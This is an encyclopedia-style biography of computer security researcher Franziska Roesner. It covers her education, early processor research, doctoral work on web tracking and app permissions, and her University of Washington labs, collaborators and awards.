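# Franziska Roesner: education, career and research in computer security and privacy

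## Education in Texas and Washington, 2004 to 2014

Franziska Roesner is a computer scientist at the University of Washington in Seattle who studies computer security and privacy. She is a professor in the Paul G. Allen School of Computer Science & Engineering (the Allen School) and co-directs its Security and Privacy Research Lab, which she joined as a doctoral student. On her homepage, she writes that she works on the security and privacy problems that end users face with existing and emerging technologies, and that she likes "to study people, build systems, and everything in between". She had picked computer science more or less by accident, and before turning to security she did research on the internal workings of processors as an undergraduate at the University of Texas at Austin (UT Austin).

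### The field and the security mindset

In *Computer Security and Privacy*, a lecture for beginners, Roesner (2020) described the job of security researchers as studying existing technologies, by attacking and measuring them, and then designing defenses and new technologies. She asked the students to consider a modern car and work out what needs protecting, who might attack it and how, and how much an attack would matter given its odds of success. Then she showed them attacks on a real car, including ones that forced the brakes on or off.

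The same lecture also covered web browsers, where the user is often the weak point. People ignore the warning that a browser shows when it cannot confirm a website's identity. In an experiment that Roesner showed the class, about 31% of people heeded one version of the warning, while about 58% heeded a version whose design pushed them toward the safe choice, even though the encryption was the same in both cases.

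The security mindset is the habit of challenging a system's assumptions and asking how someone could misuse it. Tadayoshi Kohno, who later became Roesner's doctoral advisor, thinks he coined the phrase while preparing a course in 2007, although the idea is older and had gone by names such as "professional paranoia". He explained it to his students in *How to think like a security professional*, on the University of Washington course blog. His example was an advertisement for a new product, the Miracle Foo. Most people would wonder when they could use it, but someone with the security mindset would wonder how an adversary could subvert it. Kohno taught the habit because some of the technologies in his course would inevitably be out of date in ten years, but students could apply the way of thinking to new ones.

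The security writer Bruce Schneier brought the course to a wider audience. In *The Security Mindset*, Schneier (2008) recalled an ant farm that came with a card to mail in for the ants. His friend was surprised that ants came by mail, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to any address a stranger wrote on the card. He also highlighted a post by one of Kohno's students, who had collected her car from a dealership by giving only her last name and then considered how a thief could do the same.

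Several readers objected in the comments that good engineers think about failure too. They do, but another commenter, Pat Cahalan, pointed out that engineers mostly plan for failures with no intelligence behind them, such as a flood under a building or lightning on a power line. Security people plan for an opponent who is looking for the weak spot and will change tactics on finding it.

### Computer science as a backup

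Roesner originally applied to UT Austin only for the Plan II Honors Program, according to *TXCS Alumna Finds Passion for Security and Privacy Research*, a profile for the university's computer science department (Schiff, 2020). The application form required a backup major, so she put down computer science "without really knowing what it was". The university admitted her to both. She went to the advising office to drop computer science, but an advisor persuaded her to try some courses first. Schiff wrote in July 2020 that Roesner had spent over 16 years in the field, which puts her start in 2004.

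Mike Scott's course kept Roesner in computer science. In her doctoral dissertation, *Security and Privacy from Untrusted Applications in Modern and Emerging Client Platforms* (2014), she thanked him for "hooking me on computer science" in her first semester and for encouraging her to apply to the department's honors program, Turing Scholars, which she joined in her second year. She told Schiff that she enjoyed solving problems and getting a computer to do something and having it work. She added that many people in computer science, especially those from underrepresented groups, also found the subject late and then came to love it.

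Roesner graduated in 2008 with a bachelor of science degree, according to UT Austin Computer Science's *UTCS Alum Earns CNS Emerging Leader Award* and *Franziska Roesner*, a biography from USENIX, the association that runs one of the main security conferences. Neither source mentions a separate degree from Plan II.

### First research: making loads wait

She also started doing research through Turing Scholars. She spent about two years in the group of Doug Burger, who worked on computer architecture, the design of processors. The two papers she published there address the same problem.

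A processor works on many of a program's instructions at once and runs each one as soon as its inputs are ready, so instructions can run out of order. This causes problems with memory. A "store" writes a value to memory and a "load" reads one, and the processor often has to compute the address an instruction will use before it can tell whether two instructions use the same one. Suppose a program writes a new bank balance and then, a few instructions later, reads it back. If the load runs before the store, it gets the old balance, and the processor has to discard the work in progress and redo it, which takes time.

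The load-store queue tracks the loads and stores in flight and holds each store's value until the processor can safely write it to memory. If a later load needs that value in the meantime, the queue passes it along directly. The queue also detects any load that ran too early. These tasks take a lot of searching, so big queues use a lot of power. Conventional designs make the queues bigger than necessary because they reserve a slot for each load or store well before it runs, and the slot is unused until then.

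In *Late-Binding*, Sethumadhavan, Roesner and colleagues (2007) proposed assigning an instruction's queue slot only when the instruction is ready to run. They found that the Alpha 21264, a processor with room for 64 loads and stores, would have needed no more than 32 slots 99% of the time. However, assigning slots this late means that instructions enter the queue out of order. In a conventional queue, an instruction's position shows its age, which the hardware needs to tell which store came first. The new design therefore records each instruction's age and searches on it directly. In simulation, a 32-entry queue with this design performed as well as the original 64-entry one. For a much larger research processor, with 1,024 instructions in flight, four banks of 48 entries matched an idealized queue of 1,024. Roesner, still an undergraduate, was the second of five authors on the paper, which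 appeared at the International Symposium on Computer Architecture (ISCA).

The queue detects a load that has run too early. A dependence predictor is meant to prevent this by using the load's past behavior to predict whether it should wait. Store Sets, the best predictor of the time, recorded which stores a load tended to collide with and made it wait for those. It needed a central point in the processor where it could track every arriving instruction, but architects were by then designing processors out of many small tiles, with no such point.

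Roesner, Burger and Keckler offered a way around this in *Counting Dependence Predictors*, presented at ISCA in 2008. Their predictor learns only how many stores a load should wait for, not which ones. The number is much easier to predict because it is nearly always zero or one. Across a standard set of test programs, 90.3% of the loads that ran matched no store in flight, 8.7% matched one, and 1.0% matched two or more.

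A small hardware table keeps an entry for each load, initially set to "go at once". If a load runs too early and causes an error, its entry changes to "wait for all earlier stores". While the load waits, the hardware counts how many of those stores write to the same address. If fewer than two do, the entry changes to a less strict setting. A load marked "wait for one" runs after one matching store arrives. The load can wait at the section of memory that holds its address, so the predictor needs little information from the rest of the chip.

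In her 2008 honors thesis, *Counting Dependence Predictors*, Roesner compared the design with the alternatives. She reported performance as a share of what a perfect predictor would achieve.

| Rule | Share of perfect performance |
|---|---|
| Every load waits for all earlier stores | 45% |
| No load waits | 76% |
| Load-wait table: a load waits for all earlier stores or for none | 81% |
| Counting predictor | 92% |
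| Exclusive Collision Predictor, idealized | 94% |
| Store Sets, idealized | 97% |

Roesner simulated the two predictors at the bottom of the table with a central view of the whole processor, without overhead or message delays between tiles. This gave them an unfair advantage, because a tiled processor cannot provide those conditions. The counting predictor's 92% includes the delays. Its main weakness occurs when a load is predicted to match one store but none is coming, because the load then waits for every earlier store. The problem also gets worse with size. With up to 4,096 instructions in flight, the counting predictor fell to about 85%, while the idealized Store Sets reached 94%.

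Burger supervised the thesis, and an Intel undergraduate fellowship helped pay for the research. Roesner credited a colleague, Robert McDonald, with proposing the first variant of the idea. He and Roesner are two of the five inventors named in the patent application *Dependence Prediction in a Memory System* (Burger, Keckler and colleagues, 2010). According to her University of Washington publication list, the thesis won the Austin department's award for the best undergraduate honors thesis.

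### The move to security

Despite this strong start in computer architecture, Roesner left the field for security. She had taken a security course while working for Burger, and she told Schiff that she loved learning to adopt the security mindset and sees security as "more of a worldview rather than a specific slice of CS". Schiff did not name the teacher, but it was probably Vitaly Shmatikov, whom Roesner thanked in her dissertation for first introducing her to computer security and privacy and getting her excited about it. She also thanked Burger for teaching her how to do research and for mentorship that had continued since Austin.

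Between college and graduate school, Roesner taught English in Mulhouse, in eastern France. She gives the dates as 2008 and 2009 on a personal page, which suggests she began her doctorate in Seattle in the fall of 2009.

Kohno, her advisor there, had joined the University of Washington in 2006 and has since moved to Georgetown University. His PhD, from the University of California, San Diego, was in cryptography, but he became known for examining products that people used. He and his colleagues published the first academic security analysis of real electronic voting machine software in 2003 and the first of a wireless medical implant in 2008, which helped to start medical device security as a field. He had also borrowed sample slides for teaching from Shmatikov, whom he thanked, among others, in *Computer Security and Privacy* (Kohno, 2009).

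The lab is also well known for its slightly later work on hacking cars. Kohno's group and its collaborators published their car studies in 2010 and 2011, showing that an attacker could take over a vehicle from a distance, for instance through its Bluetooth or cellular connection. If Roesner arrived in 2009, this work was happening during her first two years. She took part in it, and a slide in her 2020 lecture reads "We experimented with a real car!"

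### Doctoral training

Roesner wrote that Kohno, her advisor, gave guidance when she needed it and otherwise "let me wander off in my own directions". He chaired her committee. James Fogarty and Henry Levy were the other two members of the reading committee, the professors who formally approve a dissertation. She also thanked Andy Ko as a committee member.

Three fellowships helped support Roesner: a National Science Foundation Graduate Research Fellowship, a Marilyn Fries Endowed Regental Fellowship and a Microsoft Research PhD Fellowship. There were 198 nominees for twelve Microsoft fellowships, according to *Gabe Cohn, Franzi Roesner, Julia Schwarz win Microsoft Research Ph.D. Fellowships* (2012), a notice from UW CSE, the department that later became the Allen School.

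Helen Wang, a researcher at Microsoft, became a second mentor to Roesner, who singled her out among the collaborators on the dissertation. The two wrote a paper with Kohno and three of Wang's Microsoft colleagues on how an operating system should determine what an app may use. It won a prize at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the field's top conferences (UW CSE, *CSE’s Franzi Roesner wins “Best Practical Paper” award at IEEE Symposium*, 2012). At some point in these years Roesner also interned at Google, and she thanked Dirk Balfanz for the internship.

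It is not clear whether she took a master's degree during her doctoral studies, as American doctoral students often do. UT Austin Computer Science and USENIX mention none between her bachelor's degree and her PhD.

Roesner's dissertation dealt with the risks that untrusted applications pose on the web, on phones and in augmented reality. She defended it in June 2014, and her lab announced the result on June 14 in *Introducing Prof. Dr. Franzi Roesner* (UW Security and Privacy Research Lab, 2014). She walked at graduation that month with two colleagues from the lab, which congratulated them as Karl and Tammy in *Prof. Roxana Geambasu wins Microsoft Research Faculty Fellowship* (2014). They were presumably Karl Koscher and Tamara Denning, who both completed dissertations under Kohno that year.

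## The doctoral research on tracking and permissions

Roesner's dissertation addressed two problems with untrusted applications, which are programs that the platform cannot assume will behave well. The first problem involves embedded content. Web pages and apps usually include content from other companies, such as advertisements, maps and Facebook "Like" buttons. This content can spy on the user or interfere with the page around it, and the page can also abuse the content, for instance by tricking someone into clicking "Like". The second problem involves permissions. Phones and browsers block applications from using the camera, location and files until the user agrees, but people often agreed without understanding, and applications got more access than they needed.

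She and her collaborators built four systems in response. ShareMeNot, which limits tracking on the web, was a browser add-on that anyone could install. The other three (user-driven access control, LayerCake and world-driven access control) changed the operating system, so ordinary users could benefit only if the makers of phones, computers and headsets adopted them.

### How tracking works

A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores in a person's browser, often with a unique number in it. The browser sends the cookie back whenever it requests something from that site, which is how people stay logged in. Cookies also make tracking possible. Suppose a news site includes an advertisement from Doubleclick, Google's advertising network. The browser fetches the ad from Doubleclick, and its request normally carries Doubleclick's cookie and the address of the news page. When the same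 person opens another site with a Doubleclick ad, Doubleclick receives the same number with a different address and can add both visits to one profile. Roesner (2023) told students in a lecture, *Web Privacy*, that this works even if the person never clicks on an ad.

Roesner sorted trackers into five types by how their code behaves in the browser. Google Analytics and Doubleclick differ in what they can do, although people often mentioned them together as if they were the same.

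| Type | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Analytics | Uses a different identifier on each website, so it can follow a person only within one site | Google Analytics |
| Vanilla | Uses the same identifier on every site that embeds it | Doubleclick |
| Forced | Sends the person to the tracker's own site, for instance with a pop-up, to get around cookie blocking | InsightExpress |
| Referred | Receives the identifier from another tracker | Invite Media |
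| Personal | Belongs to a site that people also visit on purpose, often with an account | Facebook |

A tracker can belong to several types at once. If an advertising company uses Google Analytics on its own pages and other sites embed those pages, Google Analytics receives the same identifier from all of those sites and can follow people across them. Roesner saw few cases of this, but it can happen without anyone planning it.

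Roesner, Kohno and Wetherall (2012) published the classification in *Detecting and Defending Against Third-Party Tracking on the Web*, along with measurements from the fall of 2011. They wrote a Firefox add-on that visited the 500 most popular websites and up to four further pages on each, 2,098 pages in all. It found 524 trackers. Of the 500 sites, 457 had at least one tracker and 445 had one that could follow people across sites. Google Analytics was on almost 300 of the 500 sites, Doubleclick on almost 40%, and Facebook and Google's personal trackers on almost 30% each. Roesner repeated many of the measurements in November 2013 and found that little had changed.

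To estimate how much of one person's browsing a tracker could see, the researchers took the search histories of 35 AOL users from 2006, entered 300 of each user's searches and opened the top result for each. On average, Doubleclick could have recorded 39% of the pages a user visited, and for one user 66%. The averages for Facebook and Google were 23% and 21%, and these two could often attach a name to the profile because so many people had accounts with them. These figures are for what trackers could record, since the researchers could not see what the companies kept. They are probably low, because the add-on never logged in or clicked on an ad, which sometimes sets off more tracking.

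### ShareMeNot and Privacy Badger

The usual advice at the time was to block third-party cookies, which belong to a site other than the one the person is visiting. In Roesner's measurements, this reduced the number of purely vanilla trackers from 357 to one, but the number of purely personal trackers only fell from 101 to 96. Most browsers refused to store new third-party cookies but still sent old ones, and anyone who had visited Facebook already had a Facebook cookie. Firefox also refused to send old ones, but this broke the "Like" button.

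ShareMeNot kept the buttons working. In one mode, it removed the cookies from requests to Facebook and the other sites it covered until the person clicked on a button, then let them through so that the click worked as usual. In the other mode, it blocked the requests completely and put its own copy of the button on the page, so Facebook received nothing before a click. This was more private but could disrupt the page's layout.

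In a test, ShareMeNot reduced instances of tracking by the eight trackers it covered from 496 to 24. Twitter's fell from 93 to zero and Facebook's from 154 to nine. The nine remained because the add-on did not fully block a Facebook comments feature. ShareMeNot worked only for the companies on its list and did not affect ordinary advertising trackers, which people had to block by other means.

Most anti-tracking tools also relied on lists, and Roesner came to think this was a weakness. Lists go out of date, and users have to trust whoever writes them. The company that owned Ghostery, a popular blocker, also helped businesses use tracking effectively. Her later platform, TrackingObserver, instead recognized trackers by their behavior, and other developers could build tools on it.

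Roesner, Gebhart and Farrow (2023) recounted the project's history in *NSDI'23 Test of Time Award*, an interview for USENIX. In her second year as a doctoral student, Roesner was in a slump because no topic seemed important enough. Ed Lazowska, a professor in her department, advised her to stop worrying about importance and commit to one topic for a few months. She picked tracking, and then maintained ShareMeNot herself for a couple of years. It had over 16,000 active users by June 2014.

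That year Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organization, contacted her about Privacy Badger, a tracker blocker that the EFF was building. She spent part of the summer moving ShareMeNot's code into it. Gennie Gebhart, who manages the EFF's technology teams, estimated in the interview that Privacy Badger had three to five million daily users. Social buttons have become less popular, but Privacy Badger now uses ShareMeNot's approach for comment sections and embedded videos, replacing them with placeholders that the user clicks to activate them. Privacy Badger also blocks other trackers, so its popularity is not all due to ShareMeNot, but few doctoral projects have code or ideas that millions of people use daily nine years later.

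The 2012 paper won a Test of Time Award in 2023 at NSDI, the networking conference where it first appeared (USENIX, *Test of Time Awards*). Wetherall had by then become an engineer at Google (UW Security and Privacy Research Lab, 2023). IEEE (2020) gave a different Test of Time Award to the 2010 car-hacking study that Roesner co-wrote. After her doctorate, Roesner continued the tracking research with *Internet Jones and the Raiders of the Lost Trackers* (Lerner, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), which used archived web pages to trace tracking back to 1996.

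### User-driven access control

When Roesner began working on permissions, mobile systems commonly asked for them in two ways. Android showed a list of permissions when the user installed an app. Few people read or understood the list, and agreeing to it gave the app permanent access, so an app with camera permission could take photos at any time. Apple's iOS asked when an app first tried to use a resource. These prompts interrupted people, who learned to click through them, and after the first "yes" the app could use the resource at any time.

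Roesner, Kohno and colleagues proposed a different approach in *User-Driven Access Control*, which IEEE (2012) named Best Practical Paper. Someone who presses a camera button has already shown that they want the app to take a picture, so a further question is unnecessary. The difficulty is that the operating system cannot normally tell what a button in an app means. Their solution was to have the system provide the button, which they called an access control gadget. Taking a photo works like this:

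1. The app reserves a place on its screen and requests a camera button. The system draws the button there, and the app cannot change what it looks like beyond a few options such as color and size.
2. The system keeps the button inactive until it has been fully visible in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds. Otherwise, an app could make it appear under someone's finger just before a tap.
3. The person presses the button. The system accepts input only from the physical screen, mouse or keyboard, so the app cannot fake the press.
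4. A trusted program that controls the camera takes the picture at once and passes it to the app. The app gets one picture and never controls the camera, so it cannot wait and take a different one later.

For video, one press starts access and another ends it. Familiar shortcuts can also grant access. For example, pressing Ctrl-V lets an app read the clipboard once.

To find out whether this matched what people expected, Roesner and her colleagues showed 186 people screenshots of real Android apps. Most thought an app could not use the camera or send text messages before they pressed the relevant button, and that it should not be able to. In fact, an Android app with permission could do both at any time. People worried less about location. Most realized apps could get it without a button press, though most still thought they should not be able to. The sample was not representative, as 154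 of the 186 were men, but the results suggest that many people already believed they had the protection the new design would provide.

An experiment with 139 people tested whether the system needs to control how the button looks. An earlier research system had let apps design their own copy and paste buttons and showed each button's true function in text beside the cursor. Most participants (61%) did not notice the text. When the button and the text did not match, people generally believed the button, and 87% of the attacks succeeded.

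The team also examined 100 popular Android apps to see how many could work without permanent access to the camera, location and similar resources. Ninety-one needed these resources only in direct response to a user's action. Another four could have worked without permanent access if small changes were made, such as adding a proposed button for scheduling access in advance. A later chapter of the dissertation describes these 95 apps as 95% of "resource accesses", but 62% of accesses directly followed a user's action.

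For the security analysis, the researchers collected 631 known flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Most were problems such as memory errors, which no permission system would fix. Seventy involved access to the user's data or devices, and the new design would have ruled out 61 of these (36 of 44 in Chrome, or 82%, and 25 of 26 in Firefox, or 96%). That is an impressive share of the flaws the design was meant to prevent, but only about a tenth of the full list. The researchers based the figures on an analysis of the design and did not test them by attacking a finished product.

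A dishonest app could still fool people, for example by using location buttons as the circles in a game of tic-tac-toe. The design also doesn't control what an app does with a photo once it has one. The largest obstacle was adoption. The prototype ran on ServiceOS, a research operating system, and app developers could not add the buttons themselves, because only the operating system can draw and guard them. Developers would also have to give up some control over their apps' appearance. Of 55 existing buttons the team checked, 40 differed from a standard version only in color or size, but the other 15 would have needed a redesign or special approval.

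### LayerCake

A camera button of this kind is only safe if the app around it cannot tamper with it. A malicious app might cover the button with a different label, shrink it until it is unrecognizable, or send it a fake press. ServiceOS already kept applications apart on the screen, but Android did not. An advertisement in an Android app, for example, ran as part of the app, so the advertising code could use all of the app's permissions, and the app could click on its own ads to earn more money. This lack of separation may also be why Facebook offered its "Like" button to websites but not to Android apps.

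Roesner and her colleagues therefore built LayerCake, a version of Android 4.2 with about 2,400 new or altered lines of code. In LayerCake, embedded content runs as a separate program in its own window. The system places this window over a gap in the app and moves it when the user scrolls or turns the phone. To the user it looks like part of the app, but neither program can read or change what the other displays. The system sends typing to a different window only after a real touch, which prevents an app from stealing a password meant for something embedded in it. Embedded content can also refuse touches whenever it is covered, smaller than it requested, or partly off the screen.

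The team used LayerCake to build a location button, a "Like" button and a separate advertising program. An app needed only 14 lines of code to handle the location button, and an app with ads no longer had to request location access on the advertiser's behalf.

The slowdown was modest. A restaurant review app with an ad, a map and a location button inside the map took 533 milliseconds to load everything, compared with 163 without the embedded parts. Load times for two simpler apps rose from about 160 milliseconds to just over 300. The delay affected only the embedded parts, not the app's own content. A touch took 2.1 milliseconds to reach an app, or 3.6 if the system also had to redirect the typing, compared with 1.9 in ordinary Android. Running more programs at once could also use more memory and battery power, but Roesner did not measure this.

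LayerCake users could not easily tell which company an embedded item came from, and the team had not yet added the short delay that stops a button from appearing under someone's finger. Roesner released the code, but using it meant replacing the phone's operating system. Even then, app developers had little reason to choose the location button while Android still let them request permanent location access at installation. She called this an open question and suggested that app stores could examine such requests more strictly.

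### World-driven access control

Buttons do not help when an application runs all the time. Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera and small display, could run an app called Word Lens that looked for text in the wearer's surroundings and displayed a translation over it. The app needed constant access to the camera, without the user pressing anything. If the wearer walked into a locker room, the app could receive images of the people there.

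Many places already had rules about recording. Some bars banned Google Glass, and people at the AdaCamp conference wore red lanyards if they did not want to be in photos. But wearers had to notice the rule and remember to follow it. With world-driven access control, the place or object signals its rule and the device applies it automatically. The signal can be a QR code, a color, a sound, or a Bluetooth or Wi-Fi transmission. The operating system checks all camera and microphone input before any app receives it. If it detects a code on a bathroom door, it can stop sending video to apps until it detects another code on the way out. It can also cut a person out of the picture when it detects a code on their shirt.

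This creates a new danger, since a criminal could put up a sign to turn off all the cameras nearby. Users can therefore override any rule, though apps cannot. Roesner also designed "passports", digital certificates for rules. An independent authority would confirm that the requester owned the place or object, then sign the passport cryptographically so that a device could detect a forgery. Each passport would describe what it applies to, such as a set of map coordinates or a car's license plate. If someone moved it elsewhere, the description would no longer match and the device would ignore it. A passport can even include code that teaches the device to recognize a new kind of object.

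Passports offer less protection against someone who takes the sign down, because the system allows recording if it finds no rule. Roesner suggested installing a monitor to check that the signal was still there. The prototype could download a passport and install its rule in about 228 milliseconds, but it did not check signatures, so the experiments did not test how well passports resist forgery.

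To test the rest of the design, the team attached a Microsoft Kinect camera to a laptop, made a recording in each setting and compared what the system did with what it should have done.

| Setting and signal | Delay before the rule took effect | Time the rule lasted too long | Other frames missed | Other frames wrongly blocked or altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, QR code | 0 s | 0 s | 0 | 0 |
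| Bathroom, Bluetooth | 2.1 s early | 7.8 s | 0 | 0 |
| Bathroom, audible tone | 0 s | 0 s | 81 | 0 |
| Person, QR code | 13.5 s | 0 s | 88 | 0 |
| Person, color | 6.1 s | 0 s | 23 | 23 |
| Office building, Wi-Fi | 1.4 s | 0 s | 171 | 417 |

In tests with a single recording per setting, the QR code on the bathroom door worked perfectly, but protecting a person was much harder. As the person came down a hallway, the camera could not read their code until they were close, so apps would have seen them clearly for several seconds. The software also detected a visible code in only about one frame in three. Checking the last five results instead of only the latest cut the missed frames from 88 to 20 but did not shorten the initial delay. A sharper camera read the codes up to a second earlier.

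There was some demand for this kind of protection. In a survey of 131 people, 44% gave the highest possible rating to the concern that an app might access video from their own wearable camera. But world-driven access control needs even wider adoption than the camera button. Device makers would have to build it in, and gyms, bars and offices would have to put up signals that the devices can read. It also relies on the wearer being honest, because someone who wants to film in a locker room can override the rule or bring a different camera.

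## Faculty posts, laboratories, collaborators and awards

After her doctorate, Roesner stayed at the University of Washington. She considered doing research in industry but realized that she enjoyed working with students. She told Schiff that industry research lacks "the student body and the energy", while a faculty post has a "nice combination of research and teaching".

### Ranks and titles

Roesner joined the faculty as an assistant professor in 2014, the year given in *Franziska Roesner recognized with TR35 Award*, a 2017 announcement by the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab. According to the announcement, she also has a master's degree from the University of Washington and two bachelor's degrees from UT Austin, one in computer science and one in liberal arts. The liberal arts degree was presumably for Plan II.

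She was still an assistant professor in April 2017, when UT Austin Computer Science reported on an alumni award she had won, and an associate professor by July 2020, when Schiff profiled her. She probably became a full professor around 2024, but the exact date is unclear. Consumer Reports called her an associate professor in a biography from 2022 or later. An old University of Washington page has the heading "Brett Helsel Associate Professor" above papers from as late as August 2024, but another of Roesner's pages, dated March 2024, has "Brett Helsel Professor". Neither page is conclusive, because academics often list papers before they come out and "Brett Helsel Professor" could be the name of the endowment rather than her rank. She was a full professor by 2025, when the Tech Policy Lab listed her as one.

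Brett Helsel was an executive at two Seattle technology companies, F5 Networks and Isilon Systems, who liked to help young professors. He once arranged for an earlier employer to donate equipment to eight of them, because their federal grants required a matching contribution from industry. After Helsel died in 2014, his friends and family funded a Career Development Professorship in his name, which dates from 2017.

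It is unclear whether Roesner still holds the professorship. She is listed as the current holder in the Allen School's undated *Professorships & Chairs*, which includes a professorship founded in 2025, so it was updated that year or later. Her lab also used the title in August 2025. But Roesner gives only "Professor" on her homepage, last updated in May 2026, and on her teaching page from June. She may have just shortened the heading, but it would also make sense for a professorship meant for career development to pass to a younger colleague after her promotion, and the school may not have updated its list. Without an announcement either way, "Professor" is the safer title.

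### The Security and Privacy Research Lab

The lab's professors and students work on a wide range of technologies. In 2017 Kohno and several colleagues encoded malicious software in synthetic DNA, and the software took control of a computer that processed the DNA sequence. They had added a known flaw to the analysis program, so the experiment showed that such an attack is possible but not that any real laboratory was at risk. That year another team from the lab reported paying ride-share drivers in Seattle to carry sensors in their trunks for two months to look for the fake cell towers that police use to track phones. The team found three anomalies but no proof that they came from fake towers. More recently, the doctoral student Yael Eiger has studied the technology that people encounter in prison and after their release.

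Kohno co-directed the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab from 2006, the year he arrived in Seattle, until 2025. Roesner was a co-director by February 2017, when the lab published *Franziska Roesner Wins the NSF CAREER Award* (2017). David Kohlbrenner joined as a third co-director in September 2020, as the lab announced in *Welcome, Prof. David Kohlbrenner!* (2020). He studies how hardware design affects software security, and took his PhD under Hovav Shacham, who had worked with Roesner and Kohno on the car-hacking project. Some of Kohlbrenner's best-known attacks extract secret keys by exploiting how processors save time or power, so his field is close to the one Roesner left in 2008.

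Kohno joined Georgetown University in Washington, D.C., on August 1, 2025, according to the university's *Trailblazing Computer Scientist and Educator Yoshi Kohno Joins Georgetown*. He took an endowed chair in computer science and a research professorship in the Center for Digital Ethics. He said he valued Georgetown's attention to how computing and society affect each other.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner now direct the lab together. Kohlbrenner still describes himself as a co-director on his homepage, *David Kohlbrenner*, which lists courses up to spring 2026. Nirvan Tyagi, an assistant professor who builds cryptographic systems and won a teaching award in 2026, is also on the lab's faculty, but neither he nor the lab describes him as a director.

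Since Kohno left, Roesner has been the only professor on the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab's augmented reality project, which they had worked on together since 2011. The lab's *Augmented Reality, Computer Security, and Privacy* lists no current students on the project. The lab as a whole is still fairly large, with 13 doctoral students on its most recent list.

### The Tech Policy Lab

Roesner is a Faculty Associate of the Tech Policy Lab and has never been a co-director. Professors from the Allen School, the Information School and the School of Law founded the lab in 2013 to improve technology policy by bringing together technologists and policymakers. The co-directors set its research and teaching agenda, and Faculty Associates contribute expertise from their own fields. The lab's *Celebrating 10 Years* (2025) lists her as one of eight Faculty Associates, along with a linguist and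 a professor of urban planning. The lab used the same title for her in a news item on September 21, 2026.

Ryan Calo from law, Batya Friedman from information science, and Kohno co-directed the lab for its first ten years. Friedman then began winding down her university work. Aylin Caliskan, who studies bias in AI, became a co-director on January 1, 2024, and Friedman stayed on through that summer to mentor her, according to the Tech Policy Lab's *Welcome Aylin Caliskan as new TPL co-director* (2024). Kohno seems to have kept his role after moving to Georgetown.

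The two labs are easily confused because Kohno co-directed both for over a decade and ran the security lab with Roesner. When the University of Washington announced an award for Roesner in 2017, it introduced her as co-director of the "Security and Privacy Laboratory" and Kohno as co-director of both that lab and the "Tech Policy Laboratory". The labs also share students. Kaiming Cheng, Kentrell Owens and Miranda Wei did their doctorates in the security lab but appear in the Tech Policy Lab's 2025 report. Roesner is also listed among the Tech Policy Lab's "leaders" in the headline of the lab's September 2026 news item, which a reader could easily take to mean directors.

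### Collaborators

Roesner's work with Kohno began with the car experiments. She recalled being "only a first-year graduate student" when the project started, in *Tina Yeung Passes General Exam*, a 2025 news page from the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab. The team once accidentally left the car's horn stuck on outside the computer science building, a story she now tells in her security courses. The group's 2011 paper on attacking cars remotely won a Test of Time Award at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025.

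In 2011, before Google had announced Glass, Roesner and Kohno also began to study augmented reality. *Security and Privacy for Augmented Reality Systems* (Roesner, Kohno and Molnar, 2013) gave an early overview of the risks in a general computer science magazine. David Molnar worked at Microsoft Research, as Helen Wang had when she became Roesner's second mentor.

The link with Microsoft continued in 2024, when Roesner and Kohno published an article on identity and fraud in virtual worlds with three of the company's researchers, Betül Durak, Melissa Chase and Kim Laine, and Rachel McAmis, a doctoral student in the lab.

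Umar Iqbal was a postdoctoral researcher in the lab until 2023, before becoming an assistant professor at Washington University in St. Louis, as the lab announced in *Introducing Prof. Iqbal*. He worked with Roesner and Kohno on the security of systems built on language models. They first examined ChatGPT's plugins, which connected the chatbot to other companies' services, and later helped design a way to isolate such applications from each other. Plugins are a kind of untrusted application, the subject of Roesner's dissertation.

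Roesner spent a sabbatical working with Asia Biega and Lin Kyi of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy in Germany. They worked mostly remotely, which the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab regretted in its 2026 news page *Coverage of Yael Eiger's research on carceral technologies*.

### Doctoral students

Kohno's *Dissertations Advised or Co-advised* lists seven that he supervised with Roesner. The first was in September 2015, about a year after she joined the faculty.

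| Student | PhD | Subject of the dissertation | Work afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temitope Oluwafemi | 2015 | Isolating the components of mobile devices | Co-founder of Zazu |
| Ada Lerner | 2017 | Security and privacy on the web, including tracking | Wellesley College, then Northeastern University |
| Paul Vines | 2017 | Surveillance | BAE Systems, then Two Six Labs |
| Kiron Lebeck | 2019 | Augmented reality | Apple |
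| Kaiming Cheng | 2025 | Augmented reality | Meta |
| Kentrell Owens | 2025 | Technology and imbalances of power | Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy |
| Miranda Wei | 2025 | Online abuse | Princeton University, then EPFL in Switzerland |

Cheng (2025), in *Toward Safer Augmented Reality*, likewise names both professors as chairs of his committee.

Roesner was probably the only adviser of Eric Zeng and Chris Geeng, who both finished in 2022. The UW Security and Privacy Research Lab's *People* page lists both among its graduates, but Kohno does not list either among his own. Zeng, Roesner and Shrirang Mare, a postdoctoral researcher, wrote a 2017 paper about people who live in smart homes, and it won the 2026 Impact Award at the Symposium on Usable Privacy and Security.

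All four postdoctoral researchers who left the lab between 2019 and 2023 (Mare, Iqbal, Earlence Fernandes and Pardis Emami-Naeini) became assistant professors. Roesner and Kohno jointly supervised Mare, Fernandes and Emami-Naeini.

### The NSF CAREER Award

Roesner won four awards in 2017. The largest with a published sum was the National Science Foundation (NSF) CAREER Award, a research grant that the NSF calls its most prestigious award for early-career professors. *CAREER*, Roesner's poster about the project, gives the full title as "CAREER: Towards Secure Augmented Reality Platforms". According to the NSF, the grant totaled $654,901 and ran from February 15, 2017 to January 31, 2022.

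The grant was for work on what applications show or play to the user, whereas her doctoral system for headsets had limited what they could record. An app on a car's windshield could hide a pedestrian behind an advertisement or startle the driver with a loud jingle. A malicious app on a headset could show spiders to someone who is terrified of them. Bugs can also cause this kind of harm.

Roesner planned to identify these risks, test them on existing devices, and work out how an operating system could control what apps display. The devices included Microsoft's HoloLens headset and glasses from Meta, a Silicon Valley company unrelated to Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021. Controlling the display is difficult because several apps may draw over the same view at once, and the controls must not slow the apps down or make them useless.

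The project also produced ShareAR, a toolkit for developers whose apps let several people share virtual objects. Roesner discussed the work with Apple, Google, Microsoft and Niantic, the company behind *Pokémon Go*.

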